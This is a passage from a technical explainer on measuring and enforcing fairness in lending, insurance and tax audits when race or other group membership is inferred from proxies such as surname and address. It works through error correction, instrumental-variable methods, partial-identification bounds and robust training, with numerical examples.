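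|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The middle column replaces each voter's premium with the average premium for that voter's reported race. This removes any link between labelling errors and premiums, and every gap shrinks. The Black gap falls by about a third, largely because many Black voters are labelled white and many white voters are labelled Black.

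With the actual premiums, the gap for Black voters rises to 29% above its true value, while the gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters stay below their true values. After adjusting for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still overestimated, at $2.27 by inferred label compared with $1.74 by reported race. The dataset's design favours this result because location determines much of both the price and the label. An insurer's own prices also reflect each driver's record, so the overestimate could well be smaller with those prices.

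### Correcting for known error rates

An analyst who knows the make-up of each label can undo the averaging. In the first insurance example, the two label averages give two equations in the true averages for Black and white customers, B and W:

0.80B + 0.20W = 108

0.05B + 0.95W = 100.50

Subtracting gives 0.75(B − W) = 7.50, so the gap is $10. This correction is valid only if errors in the inferred groups are unrelated to price. In the second example, it would turn $15.25 into $20.33, about twice the true gap.

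For yes-or-no decisions, Zhu and colleagues relax this assumption by using separate error rates for each decision. The correction can then account for a proxy that mislabels more of the approved applicants than of the refused ones. They estimate the error rates from the pattern of agreement among three proxies.

Three proxies that err independently and are each right 70% of the time all agree 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of the time, compared with 25% for three coin flips, so their accuracy can be inferred from how often they agree. In the general case with two groups, the three unknowns are the share of people in group b and the error rate for each group. Counting how many of the three proxies assign each person to b gives four frequencies that sum to one, which is enough to solve for the three unknowns. Two proxies give only three frequencies, which is not enough.

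The method requires three proxies that each do better than chance, share the same error rates, and make their mistakes independently once the true group is fixed. Independence was doubtful on COMPAS, where all three proxies guessed race from names. The true disparity there was about 20 points. Across seven models, estimates from uncorrected labels were off by 41–51% of the true value, and the weighted estimator was off by 58–67%. Correcting with one set of error rates for everyone reduced the error to 11–31%. Using separate rates for each decision, which is better in theory, left errors of 15–45%, and for two of the models it was slightly worse than no correction. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the conditions failing within the smaller subsets.

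Their second test used photographs of celebrities, with sex as the protected attribute and smiling as the outcome. When the proxies were right 58% of the time, the correction reduced the error in the estimated disparity from 78% to 9% or 20%, depending on the version. When the proxies were right 82% of the time, the uncorrected error was only 7%, and one version of the correction raised it to 21%. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the experiment added random noise to the proxies in a way that satisfies the independence condition. Even so, they suggest that correcting an already accurate proxy can increase the error. Zhu and colleagues recommend the method when a proxy is wrong at least 15% of the time or the disparity is at least ten points.

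### Surname as an instrument

Another approach keeps the probabilities but replaces the weighted estimator's assumption. McCartan and colleagues call their method Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE). It uses surname as an instrumental variable for race, meaning a variable that is related to race but has no other connection to the outcome. Among people of the same race in the same place, surname must not help to predict the decision. If so, then for every surname s in place g,

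P(Ŷ = 1 | s, g) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | r, g) P(r | s, g)

where the sum runs over all races r. The lender's files supply the left-hand side and BISG supplies the last factor. Only the approval rates by race are unknown, and each additional surname adds an equation without adding an unknown.

Suppose two surnames are equally common among a lender's customers in one town. People with the first surname are 80% Black and 20% white, and 52% of them get loans. People with the second are 20% Black and 80% white, and 58% of them get loans. The only pair of group approval rates that fits both surnames is 50% for Black customers and 60% for white customers, a gap of 10 points. Thresholding estimates the gap at 6 points, and weighting estimates it at 3.6.

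With thousands of surnames, the equations never fit exactly, and ordinary least squares can return approval rates below zero or above 100%. BIRDiE therefore fits a Bayesian model. It starts with a guess at the approval rates, updates each person's membership probability using the decision that person received, recalculates the rates from the updated probabilities, and repeats until the rates stop changing. For example, if the current rates are 50% for Black customers and 60% for white customers, a customer with a 0.50 probability of being Black has that probability lowered to 0.45 after an approval. The analyst can assume that the rates are the same everywhere, estimate them separately for each place, or choose a compromise in which the estimates for places with few people also draw on data from other places.

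McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on party registration in North Carolina, where voters report their race. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. The standard estimate from BISG probabilities was 24.1 points, and BIRDiE's was 48.5. Both estimates used the same probabilities, so most of the standard estimate's error came from how it combined them with the outcome.

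BIRDiE's instrument fails if decision-makers respond to names. A manager who reads job applications may see the name and address but not the applicant, and may discriminate on those clues. The weighted estimator handles this case well because the proxy includes everything that influences the manager. If names are removed from the applications, BIRDiE's assumption is plausible. A car dealer who meets customers in person can treat them differently by race even when they share a surname and a neighbourhood, which breaks the weighted estimator's assumption.

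Broad racial categories also cause a problem because a surname can predict loan approval even within one category. For example, an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to have a high income, and therefore to be approved for a loan. Like BISG, BIRDiE also needs calibrated probabilities.

The choice between the two estimators has to rest on how the decisions were made, or on true labels for some of the people. Running both does not settle which assumption holds. McCartan and colleagues prove that within a given area the weighted and least-squares estimates coincide only if the proxy identifies race perfectly or the weighted estimate of the gap is zero.

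### Regressing on the probabilities

Fisher and colleagues, who work at or with the vendor Stratyfy, propose a simpler method related to BIRDiE. Their method regresses the decisions directly on the membership probabilities, using one regression for the whole file. It recovers the true approval rates if the probabilities are calibrated and surname and address affect the decision only through race.

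The restriction on addresses is severe. In the two-neighbourhood examples, the probability of belonging to group a differs by 0.4 between the neighbourhoods, so the regression divides the difference in their approval rates by 0.4. For the lender that ignores neighbourhood, this gives 8 / 0.4 = 20 points, which is correct. For the lender that approves only the rich neighbourhood, it gives 100 / 0.4 = 250 points, which is impossible because a disparity cannot exceed 100 points. With real data, the error would seldom be this obvious.

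This matters for the dispute over Ally. The CFPB's 2014 report on its proxy method did not explain how the Bureau calculated disparities from probabilities, and Fisher and colleagues point out that a later analyst assumed it had used the probabilities directly in a regression. If that assumption is right, any exaggeration in the Bureau's own figures could have come from prices that varied between neighbourhoods for reasons other than race, but not from cut-offs.

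Fisher and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by dropping the address and inferring race from surname alone. This loses precision, particularly for Black borrowers, whose surnames are comparatively weak predictors of race. They also adjust the starting probabilities for income, because mortgage applicants are not representative of the population. On partly simulated data from Los Angeles mortgages in 2023, their method reduced the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. The larger error came from a weighted estimator that used the standard starting probabilities, so some of the improvement is due to the income adjustment and not the regression.

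### The gap among similar applicants

The methods so far mostly concern the overall gap, but a lender accused of discrimination will usually answer that its groups differ in creditworthiness. Kurbucz (2026), in *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration*, gives a formula for the gap that remains among applicants with the same credit features X. Write p for an applicant's probability of belonging to the group, and let m(X) and r(X) be the average outcome and the average p among applicants with features X. The gap is

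τ = E[p(Ŷ − m(X))] / V, where V = E[(p − r(X))²]

The quantity V measures how much the membership probability still varies among applicants with the same credit features.

Suppose everyone in the earlier two-surname example has the same credit record. The average approval rate is 55% and the average probability of being Black is 0.5. Half the applicants have p = 0.8 and an approval rate 3 points below average, while the other half have p = 0.2 and a rate 3 points above average. The numerator is (0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 3) / 2 = −0.9 points. Since V = 0.3² = 0.09, the formula gives τ = −10 points, the same gap as before.

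The formula assumes that once an applicant's true group and credit features are fixed, p carries no further information about the outcome. This again rules out lenders who respond to names or neighbourhoods themselves. The formula also assumes that τ is the same at every level of X. If it isn't, the result is an average that gives more weight to the levels of X where p varies most.

τ cannot be identified when V is zero, which happens if the credit features determine p. For example, if an auditor infers race from census tracts and then controls for census tract, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Kurbucz constructs populations that have different values of τ but would produce identical data, so a larger sample would not help. Estimates are also unreliable when V is small. In simulations with 1,000 people and a true effect of 1, the typical error was 0.16 when V was 0.056 and 2.6 when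 V was 0.002.

Turning probabilities into labels gave worse estimates than using the probabilities directly. In another set of simulations, again with a true effect of 1, labels assigned using a cut-off of one half gave average estimates of 0.25 with the most informative proxy and 0.09 with the least informative.

The most demanding assumption is conditional calibration, which means that among applicants with the same p and the same credit features, a share p belongs to the group. Overall calibration is not enough. If p is off by up to 0.05 in the surname example, the estimated gap can be wrong by a sixth, or about 1.7 points. If the two surnames had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the same miscalibration could double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

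BISG may well fail this condition. Kurbucz proves that a correctly calculated probability satisfies it if the probability uses all the information in X and more, and gives BISG in lending audits as an example. But a surname and an address do not determine anyone's credit score or income, so the proof does not cover BISG when X includes them. In a mixed neighbourhood where white residents are richer, for example, a high-income applicant is more likely to be white than BISG's probability implies. Where some applicants have reported their race, an auditor can test whether credit features still predict membership after allowing for p. If they do, the auditor can use those applicants' data to recalibrate the probabilities before applying the formula to everyone else.

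## The range of disparities consistent with the data

Each method of estimating a disparity from inferred groups needs an added assumption to produce a single number, usually one that the lender cannot confirm from its own files. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) derived the range of disparities that remain possible without such an assumption. This range can be too wide to determine which group is worse off.

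### One unknown for each proxy value

The auditor has the two unlinked datasets described earlier. The loan file contains the decisions Ŷ, the proxy variables Z and sometimes the true outcomes Y, while the census tables contain Z and the group A. The method assumes that the two populations have the same group make-up at each value of Z.

Consider everyone with the same proxy value, such as the residents of one neighbourhood. The census gives p, the share who belong to group a. The loan file gives q, the share whom the bank approved. Neither gives t, the share who belong to a and were also approved:

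| | Group a | Group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | t | q − t | q |
| Refused | p − t | 1 − p − q + t | 1 − q |
| Total | p | 1 − p | 1 |

Once t is known, the totals determine the other three cells, so there is one unknown for each proxy value. A larger loan file would give a more precise estimate of q but no information about t.

Kallus and colleagues prove that the demographic disparity is unidentified whenever a positive share of people have proxy values at which both groups are present and the bank makes both decisions. At least two different disparities then fit both datasets exactly. Almost any real dataset meets this condition.

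The theorem leaves two ways to get a single answer. The first is to use a proxy that fully determines either the group or the decision, so that p or q is always 0 or 1. The proxy can determine the group in some neighbourhoods and the decision in others. The second is to assume that group and decision are independent given the proxy, which sets t equal to pq. The weighted estimator relies on this assumption. Kallus and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic in most cases, because the proxy can include only variables that appear in both datasets. Surname and address, for example, are unlikely to account for every connection between race and lending.

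### From the table to an interval

The table does limit t, because no cell can be negative. The two cells for group a require t to be at least 0 and at most p. The two cells for group b require it to be at most q and at least p + q − 1. Together:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ t ≤ min(p, q)

The classical Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds give the smallest and largest possible overlap between two groups when only the size of each is known. If 70% of a neighbourhood's residents belong to group a and the bank approves 73% of all residents, at least 43% of residents must be approved members of group a.

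Raising t hands an approval from group b to group a, so it raises a's approval rate and lowers b's. The disparity is therefore smallest when t is at its lower limit for every proxy value, and largest when t is always at its upper limit. Write T for the average of t over the whole population. Then

Δ(a, b) = T / P(A = a) − (P(Ŷ = 1) − T) / P(A = b)

The auditor averages the lower limits to get one end of the interval and the upper limits to get the other. Every disparity in between also fits both datasets, so no narrower interval is justified without a further assumption. (The same set of possible group assignments can also be used in training, by requiring a model to be fair under all of them.)

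Neighbourhood-level data can reveal very little about the disparity, as in the example of the lender that favours group b by 10 points within each of two mirror-image neighbourhoods. In the rich neighbourhood, which has 70 members of a, the bank approves 73 people, of whom between 43 and 70 belong to a. In the poor one, which has 30 members of a, it approves 27 people, of whom between 0 and 27 belong to a. Group a, which has 100 members in total, therefore receives between 43 and 97 of the bank's 100 loans, and b receives the rest. The approval rate for a minus the rate for b could be anything from −14 to +94 percentage points.

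The same calculation for all four lenders in those neighbourhoods gives:

| Lending policy | True disparity | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one | 40 | 40 only |
| Favours b by 10 points in each neighbourhood | 10 | −14 to +94 |
| Favours a by 10 points in each neighbourhood | 30 | −6 to +86 |
| Approves 60% of a and 40% of b in both neighbourhoods | 20 | −52 to +68 |

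The first range is a single value because the neighbourhood fully determines the decision. For the other three lenders, the data do not determine even the sign of the disparity.

Subtracting one end from the other gives a formula for the width:

width = E[min(p, 1 − p, q, 1 − q)] / (P(A = a) P(A = b))

For the second lender, the width is 0.27 / 0.25 = 1.08, or 108 points. Under the formula, predicting the decision well narrows the interval as much as predicting the group well. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group and approval rates stayed the same, the width would fall to 0.05 / 0.25, or 20 points, and the interval would run from +36 to +56.

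### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on the same public mortgage data as Chen and colleagues, which include race but not surnames. Kallus and colleagues used 14,903 applications from white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander people with incomes of up to $100,000. Their proxies for race were county, income, or both.

Every interval contained the true disparity, but all were fairly wide and included zero. Using income as well as county barely narrowed them. The limited sample added little uncertainty by comparison, so collecting more applications would hardly have helped.

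They also tried a mild smoothness assumption, that the racial mix among approved applicants and among refused applicants changes only gradually as income rises. They set the permitted rate of change as low as the data allowed. With income as the proxy, this was enough to show that white applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate. The size of that gap and the direction of the gap between white and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants remained unclear.

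The results were more informative for warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. The data covered 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients whose doctors had found the right dose by adjusting it over several weeks. An algorithm recommended a high or low dose, with a cutoff of 35 milligrams a week. The disparity was the gap between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the algorithm recommended one.

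Bounding this gap takes one more step because the number of patients in each group who needed a high dose is also unknown. To find a group's lowest possible rate, the auditor assigns it the fewest correctly identified patients and the most missed patients that the data allow.

With two genes as the proxy, the interval for Asian patients compared with everyone else lay entirely below zero. The auditor could therefore establish, without knowing any patient's race, that the algorithm was more likely to miss an Asian patient who needed a high dose. When Kallus and colleagues added current medications to the proxy, they could also conclude that the true positive rate was higher for Black patients than for everyone else. The comparison between white and Black patients remained unclear with every proxy.

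The genes narrow the interval considerably because they vary with ancestry and also help to determine the dose. A lender has no comparable variables. County and income predicted race only weakly and the bank's decision hardly at all.

### When the auditor has the model

An auditor who can run the lender's model does not need records of past decisions, but still needs to know how the model's inputs vary with race. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that scores applicants on savings and occupation. The bank's data link savings to occupation, and a census links occupation to ethnicity, but no dataset contains all three.

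If each variable has two values, there are eight combinations and six independent equations, which leaves two unknowns. The method tries 100 values of each unknown, giving up to 10,000 candidate populations, and calculates the disparity in every one. This becomes impractical as variables are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, could find the smallest and largest disparities directly.

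In 25,000 simulated scenarios, the range always contained the true demographic disparity, and its average width was 57 points. Ramineni and colleagues suggest using the average of the candidates as a single estimate, since its mean error across the scenarios was only −0.2 points. But a small mean error is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate in any one scenario. The errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, and if the random scenarios favoured neither group, always estimating zero disparity would also have given a mean error close to zero.

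Their tests on real data give a better reason to calculate a range. In the Adult income dataset, they compared the rates of favourable predictions for women and men. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission regards a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Every candidate population gave a ratio below that level, so an auditor could report the result without choosing among the candidates.

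They also estimated the ratio by assuming that the inputs missing from the census were independent of the protected attribute given the shared variables. The error was 0.047 on Adult and practically zero on COMPAS. A more elaborate model with a hidden variable had errors of 0.162 on Adult and 0.001 on COMPAS. Without the complete data, an auditor could not have known which dataset fit these assumptions.

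### Race and tax audits in the United States

The largest study of this kind, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), added assumptions because the bounds alone were too wide. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so the study used names and addresses to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black, for about 148 million tax returns from 2014. The IRS had audited roughly 780,000 of those returns.

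The study rejects the assumption-free bounds as largely uninformative, even about the direction of the gap. Its appendix sorts taxpayers into 20 bands by their probability of being Black. Applying the interval formula to those bands gives an audit rate for Black taxpayers that could be anywhere from about 0.5 percentage points lower than for everyone else to 4.3 points higher. The overall audit rate was only about 0.5%, and at the upper end of the interval every audited taxpayer would be Black. Finer bands would narrow the interval somewhat.

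Elzayn and colleagues instead bracketed the gap between two familiar estimates: the weighted estimate, Δ_W, and the slope from a regression of audits on the membership probabilities, Δ_R. Let B be 1 for Black taxpayers and 0 for others, let p now be each taxpayer's probability of being Black, and let Ŷ be 1 for an audit. If the probabilities are calibrated, then with enough data

Δ_W = Δ − E[Cov(Ŷ, B | p)] / Var(B)

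Δ_R = Δ + E[Cov(Ŷ, p | B)] / Var(p)

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same p. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, it audits those with a higher p more often. If both are positive on average, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Bounding the gap this way requires knowing only the signs of the covariances, not that either is zero.

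There are reasons to expect both covariances to be positive. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried taxpayers who claim children may face a higher risk of audit, which names and addresses only partly reflect. Some research also associates distinctively Black names with lower incomes, and audit rates fall with income over part of the range. To check, the researchers matched 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters report their race, and found that both covariances were positive.

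The estimated audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than the rate for everyone else, or 2.9 to 4.7 times that rate. In the matched North Carolina sample, the true gap was 0.8 points, and the two estimates after recalibration were 0.5 and 1.1 points.

Elzayn and colleagues also searched for the smallest and largest gaps that fit the 20 bands and both sign assumptions, and found 0.81 and 1.35 points. The assumptions therefore account for nearly all of the reduction in the range's width, from almost five points to about half a point.

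The two-neighbourhood lenders show that assuming the wrong sign can exclude the true disparity from the range. For the lender that favours group a within each neighbourhood, both assumptions hold, and they raise the lower end of the range from −6 to +21.6 points while leaving the upper end at +86. For the lender that favours b, the first assumption is false, and imposing it gives a range of +18.4 to +94, although the true disparity is 10. The two lenders' loan files look much alike, since the first lender made 77 approvals in one neighbourhood and 23 in the other, and the second made 73 and 27.

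This risk materialized in the tax study. Among taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes, the researchers could not establish the sign of the second covariance, and the true gap for this group in North Carolina was slightly above the supposed upper limit. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023), which shares several authors with the tax study, extends the approach to other measures, such as equal opportunity. Each new measure needs its own check of the signs.

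Once the researchers knew the direction of the gap, they could look for a cause. Most of the gap arose among EITC claimants, whom the IRS selects for audit largely by automated methods that do not use race. The researchers simulated other selection rules on returns that the IRS had audited at random. Selecting claimants by the tax credits they were predicted to have overclaimed produced an audit rate 1.8 to 2.6 percentage points higher for Black claimants. When claimants were selected by total predicted underpayment instead, the rate was 1.3 to 1.9 points lower for Black claimants. The largest underpayments came mainly from unreported business income, and the claimants responsible were disproportionately not Black. Audits of returns with substantial business income also cost more, about $370 each compared with $23 for other EITC returns.

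### Are wide intervals any use?

An interval from −14 to +94 points is of little use to a regulator. It neither confirms nor rules out a five-point gap, the trigger in Colorado's draft insurance test, and a lender might argue in its defence that the interval includes zero. The ends of the interval can also require strange behaviour. To reach −14, the bank would have to approve every member of b but only 61% of a in the rich neighbourhood, and 39% of b but nobody from a in the poor one.

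Kallus and colleagues reply that a large interval is "an important warning about drawing any conclusions from highly flawed data". The warning is justified for the second lender, because the thresholded and weighted estimates both lie inside the interval and both are wrong. Ruling out strange lending patterns, however unlikely they may be, requires knowing how the bank makes decisions, and neither dataset contains that information.

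Such an interval is not enough to decide a case, and one that includes zero is not evidence of fairness. It is most useful alongside an estimate that relies on assumptions, because the difference in width shows how much those assumptions narrow the range. In the tax study, that comparison gives a sceptical reader reason to examine the two covariances and the North Carolina match, because a larger sample of tax returns would not resolve the uncertainty.

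An auditor can also use the width of the range to decide what data to collect. For the second lender, unlimited records without group labels leave a range of 108 points, while true labels for a random 200 people in each group would cut the uncertainty to about 20 points.

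## Training under fairness constraints with an unreliable group label

A lender that wants a model to approve both groups at equal rates needs to know each applicant's group during training, but often it can only guess. The simplest approach is to label each person with their most likely group and train as if the labels were correct. The resulting model can still approve the true groups at different rates, even if its approval rates are equal across the labels.

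Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, prove this with a counterexample. In a version with 200 people, groups a and b have 100 members each, and an existing model gives everyone a score between 0 and 1. In group a, 80 people have scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and 20 have scores from 0.75 to 1. In group b, 60 people score between 0.5 and 0.75 and 40 score between 0.75 and 1. Membership has to be inferred from the score alone. Anyone at or below 0.5 must belong to a, and anyone above 0.5 more probably belongs to b, so 80 people are labelled a and 120 are labelled b, including 20 who actually belong to a.

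The most accurate predictions that are independent of the label come from adding 0.3 to every score with label a and subtracting 0.2 from every score with label b. Scores under both labels then run evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, and a lender that approves everyone above 0.55 approves half of each label. But the 20 mislabelled members of a had top scores, so all of them get loans. The table compares three ways of choosing 100 people to approve:

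| Rule | Approved, group a | Approved, group b |
|---|---|---|
| Highest original scores | 20% | 80% |
| Scores equalised between labels | 60% | 40% |
| Scores equalised using membership probabilities | 50% | 50% |

The label-based correction overshoots. It turns a 60-point advantage for b into a 20-point advantage for a.

The rule in the last row uses no more information than the others. It approves all 60 people above 0.75, 10 of the 60 between 0.5 and 0.75, and 30 of the 80 at the bottom. To find it, the lender keeps the membership probabilities instead of rounding them. When the model sees only the features X, the demographic disparity is

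Δ(a, b) = E[Ŷ v(X)], where v(x) = P(A = a | x) / P(A = a) − P(A = b | x) / P(A = b)

In the example, v is 2 for the lowest scores, −2 for the middle scores and −2/3 for the highest scores, where a third of the people belong to group a. The formula is the weighted estimator, which is safe only when the proxy includes everything the model uses, as it does here.

A second shortcut, which also fails, is to build a model that is fair when it receives the true group and then give it the guessed group. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group a and from 0.5 to 1 in group b. A rule that uses the true group can rescale both sets of scores to the same range and approve half of each group. If it receives the most likely group instead, it approves 25% of a and 50% of b.

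Generali Lince and colleagues use v(x) in a method called FAUST, which adjusts the predictions of a trained regression model for two groups. FAUST needs group labels in the training data to learn the membership probabilities, but it doesn't need them for new applicants. They tested it on first-year grades at US law schools and crime rates in US communities. FAUST matched or beat earlier methods that also work without the group at prediction time. The version that relied on the most likely label gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

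### How far the true groups can drift

A counterexample shows that the guess can mislead but not by how much. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, derive a limit. Write Â for the recorded label. Let p_j be the distribution of features and outcomes among true members of group j, and p̂_j the distribution among people with the label j. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event E:

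TV(p_j, p̂_j) = max over E of |p_j(E) − p̂_j(E)|

The model's approval rate among true members of group j differs from its rate among people labelled j by at most the total variation distance TV(p_j, p̂_j). If training forces the labelled group's approval rate to equal the overall rate, the true group's rate is therefore within TV(p_j, p̂_j) of the overall rate.

A lender cannot compute that distance without knowing who belongs to j. It may, however, know how often the label is wrong. Wang and colleagues show that if the label has the right number of people in it, so that P(A = j) = P(Â = j), then

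TV(p_j, p̂_j) ≤ P(Â ≠ A | A = j)

An example with 100 true members and 100 people with the label shows why. If 10% of the true members have the wrong label, the two sets share 90 people, so the label misses 10 members and includes 10 outsiders. At worst, the bank approves all 10 missing members and none of the outsiders, or the reverse. The approval rates of the two sets then differ by 10 percentage points, which is the largest violation that a 10% error rate permits.

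That figure compares one group with the overall rate, and the gap between two groups can be twice as large. Suppose groups a and b each have 100 members, 10 members of each carry the other's label, and the model approves 50 people under each label. If it approves all 10 mislabelled members of a and refuses all 10 mislabelled members of b, it approves 60% of a and 40% of b.

The formula can fail when the condition on group sizes is not met. In the opening counterexample, every member of b has the correct label, so b's error rate is zero and the formula would give a bound of zero on the violation. Yet the model approves 40% of b, against 50% overall. The bound does not apply because the label b covers 120 people while the group has only 100 members, which violates the condition. The true distance for b is 0.1, equal to the 10-point shortfall.

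Random mistakes also violate the condition whenever groups differ in size. If 10% of a group of 900 and 10% of a group of 100 are given the other group's label, the smaller group's label covers 180 people, half of whom belong to the larger group. A lender that knows only the 10% error rate would badly underestimate that share.

The bound is looser still for equal opportunity, because the true positive rate covers only people who would repay, and the 10 missing members and 10 outsiders could all be among them. The bound is the distance divided by the share of the group that would repay. With a distance of 0.1 and a repayment share of 25%, the true positive rate could be 40 percentage points too low.

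These are worst cases. If mislabelled people resemble the rest of their true group, mixing the labels only shrinks the measured gap, and the lender can compensate by setting a tighter limit on it. With two equally large groups and 10% random errors, the measured gap is 0.8 times the true one, so keeping it within 4 points keeps the true gap within 5. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Lamy and colleagues that, with two groups, tightening the tolerance in this way is enough. But a surname proxy's errors are seldom random, and the bound covers non-random errors.

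### Training against every distribution near the label

Wang and colleagues propose two training methods that guarantee fairness for the true groups if the stated error rates are correct. The first uses distributionally robust optimization (DRO). For each group j, the model must satisfy the fairness constraint under every distribution in an uncertainty set, which contains all distributions within total variation distance γ_j of p̂_j, the data distribution for people labelled j. The set includes the true group's distribution if γ_j is at least as large as the distance between that distribution and p̂_j.

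In the data, a distribution is a set of weights on people. Everyone with the label j starts with an equal weight and everyone else with zero. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Adjust the model slightly to lower its average loss plus a penalty for each violated constraint, calculated with the current weights.
2. Raise the penalty on any group whose constraint the model still violates.
3. Move each group's weights towards the people who make its violation larger. These may be people with a different label.
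4. If the weights have moved further than γ_j allows, pull them back to the nearest permitted set.

After the last round, the method keeps the model with the lowest loss among those that met the robust constraints.

This protection can severely restrict which models are allowed. Suppose the constraint says that each group's approval rate must be at least the overall rate, and γ is 0.1 for every group. The part of the algorithm that picks the weights, called the adversary, can move 10% of a group's weight from approved applicants to refused ones, which lowers the group's approval rate by 10 points. Every labelled group would therefore have to exceed the overall rate by 10 points. This is impossible because the overall rate is their average, so only a model that approves everyone or no one can satisfy the constraint.

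A tolerance of exactly 10 points removes the contradiction, but the robust constraint then requires equal approval rates across the labels, which the naive method already requires. For approval rates, DRO amounts to subtracting γ from the tolerance. With a 10% error rate and a 5-point tolerance, the robust constraint can be met only if the model stops distinguishing between applicants.

### Soft assignments

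The DRO adversary does not account for facts that the lender often knows. It can give one refused applicant the weight of ten, and it treats all mislabelling alike even when, for example, members of b often record themselves as a but the reverse is rare.

The second method uses the sets of possible group assignments that Kallus and colleagues derived for audits, and trains a model to be fair under all of them. Let w(j | ŷ, y, k) be the share of people with label k, decision ŷ and true outcome y who belong to group j. Nobody observes these shares, but for each label they must average to a known number:

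Σ w(j | ŷ, y, k) P(Ŷ = ŷ, Y = y | Â = k) = P(A = j | Â = k)

where the sum runs over both decisions and both outcomes. For each combination of ŷ, y and k, the shares must also be non-negative and add up to one across the groups. The right-hand side is the noise model, which the lender can estimate from a separate dataset that records both the label and the true group. The two need not even have the same categories. Wang and colleagues give the example of country of residence as the label and language spoken at home as the group.

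Each round of training now looks like this:

1. Count how many people fall into each combination of label, decision and outcome under the current model.
2. Solve a linear program for the admissible shares that make the penalised violations as large as possible.
3. Hold those shares fixed and adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss and the violations.
4. Raise the penalties on constraints that the model still violates.

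Suppose each of two group labels is assigned to 100 people, 10 of whom actually belong to the other group. Under each label, 40 people would repay and the model approves 36 of them, so the measured true positive rate is 90% for both.

For group b's worst case, both adversaries first remove 10 approved repayers from the people with label b, leaving 26. DRO then adds weight equal to 10 refused repayers to the 4 already there, for a true positive rate of 26 / 40, or 65%. But only 4 refused repayers carry the label a. The linear program can add those 4 and must fill the other 6 places with non-repayers, who don't count towards the rate, so its worst case is 26 / 34, or 76%. An accurate model makes few mistakes for the linear program to reassign. When a model approves about half the people under each label and the constraint concerns approval rates, the two adversaries usually find the same worst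 case, so soft assignments make the constraint no easier to satisfy.

The admissible shares depend on the model's decisions, so they change with every adjustment to the model, and the training problem is not convex even when the loss is convex. Wang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the algorithm converges to a nearly optimal model that nearly satisfies the constraints. That version must fully solve a hard optimisation problem in each round, and it returns a random mixture of models. The four steps above describe the practical version, which has no such proof. If the practical version finds a model that satisfies the robust constraints, the guarantee for the true groups still holds.

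### What the guarantees cost on real data

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on two public datasets in which they knew the true groups. The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups were white, Black and other, and the constraint allowed each group's true positive rate to fall at most 5 points below the overall rate. The second dataset, here called Credit, covers 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, and the task is to predict who defaults. The groups were three levels of education, and the constraints applied to both true and false positive rates, with a tolerance of 3 points.

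To create noisy labels, they picked between 10% and 50% of people at random and moved each to another group, also at random. All the models were linear, and the noisy label was one of the inputs. The table gives the average error rate over ten random splits of the data:

| Share of wrong labels | Adult, DRO | Adult, soft assignments | Credit, DRO | Credit, soft assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
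| 10% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 20.6% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 15.7% | 20.9% | 18.2% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 21.2% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 20.9% | 18.8% | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 21.1% |

An unconstrained model had an error rate of 14.5% on Adult and 18.0% on Credit, but exceeded the fairness tolerance by 2.3 and 2.6 points respectively. A model trained with the true groups met the constraints with nearly the same error rates, 14.6% and 18.0%. The increase in error shown in the table therefore comes almost entirely from not knowing the groups, rather than from the fairness constraints.

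The naive method, which trusted the noisy labels, had an error rate close to that of the model with true groups at every noise level. It always satisfied the constraints for the noisy labels, but its violations for the true groups grew as the noise increased. For both robust methods, the average violation was zero or negative in 16 of the 20 settings and positive by at most 0.4 points in the other 4, which is within the sampling error.

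The error rates look worse when compared with those of a model that always predicts "no", which is wrong for about 24% of people in Adult (those who earn more than $50,000) and about 22% of customers in Credit (those who defaulted). That model also satisfies the constraints, because its true and false positive rates are zero for everyone. On Credit, ordinary training lowers the error rate by about 4 percentage points relative to that model. DRO kept less than 40% of this improvement at every noise level, while soft assignments kept most of it up to 20% noise but only about a fifth at 40% noise and above.

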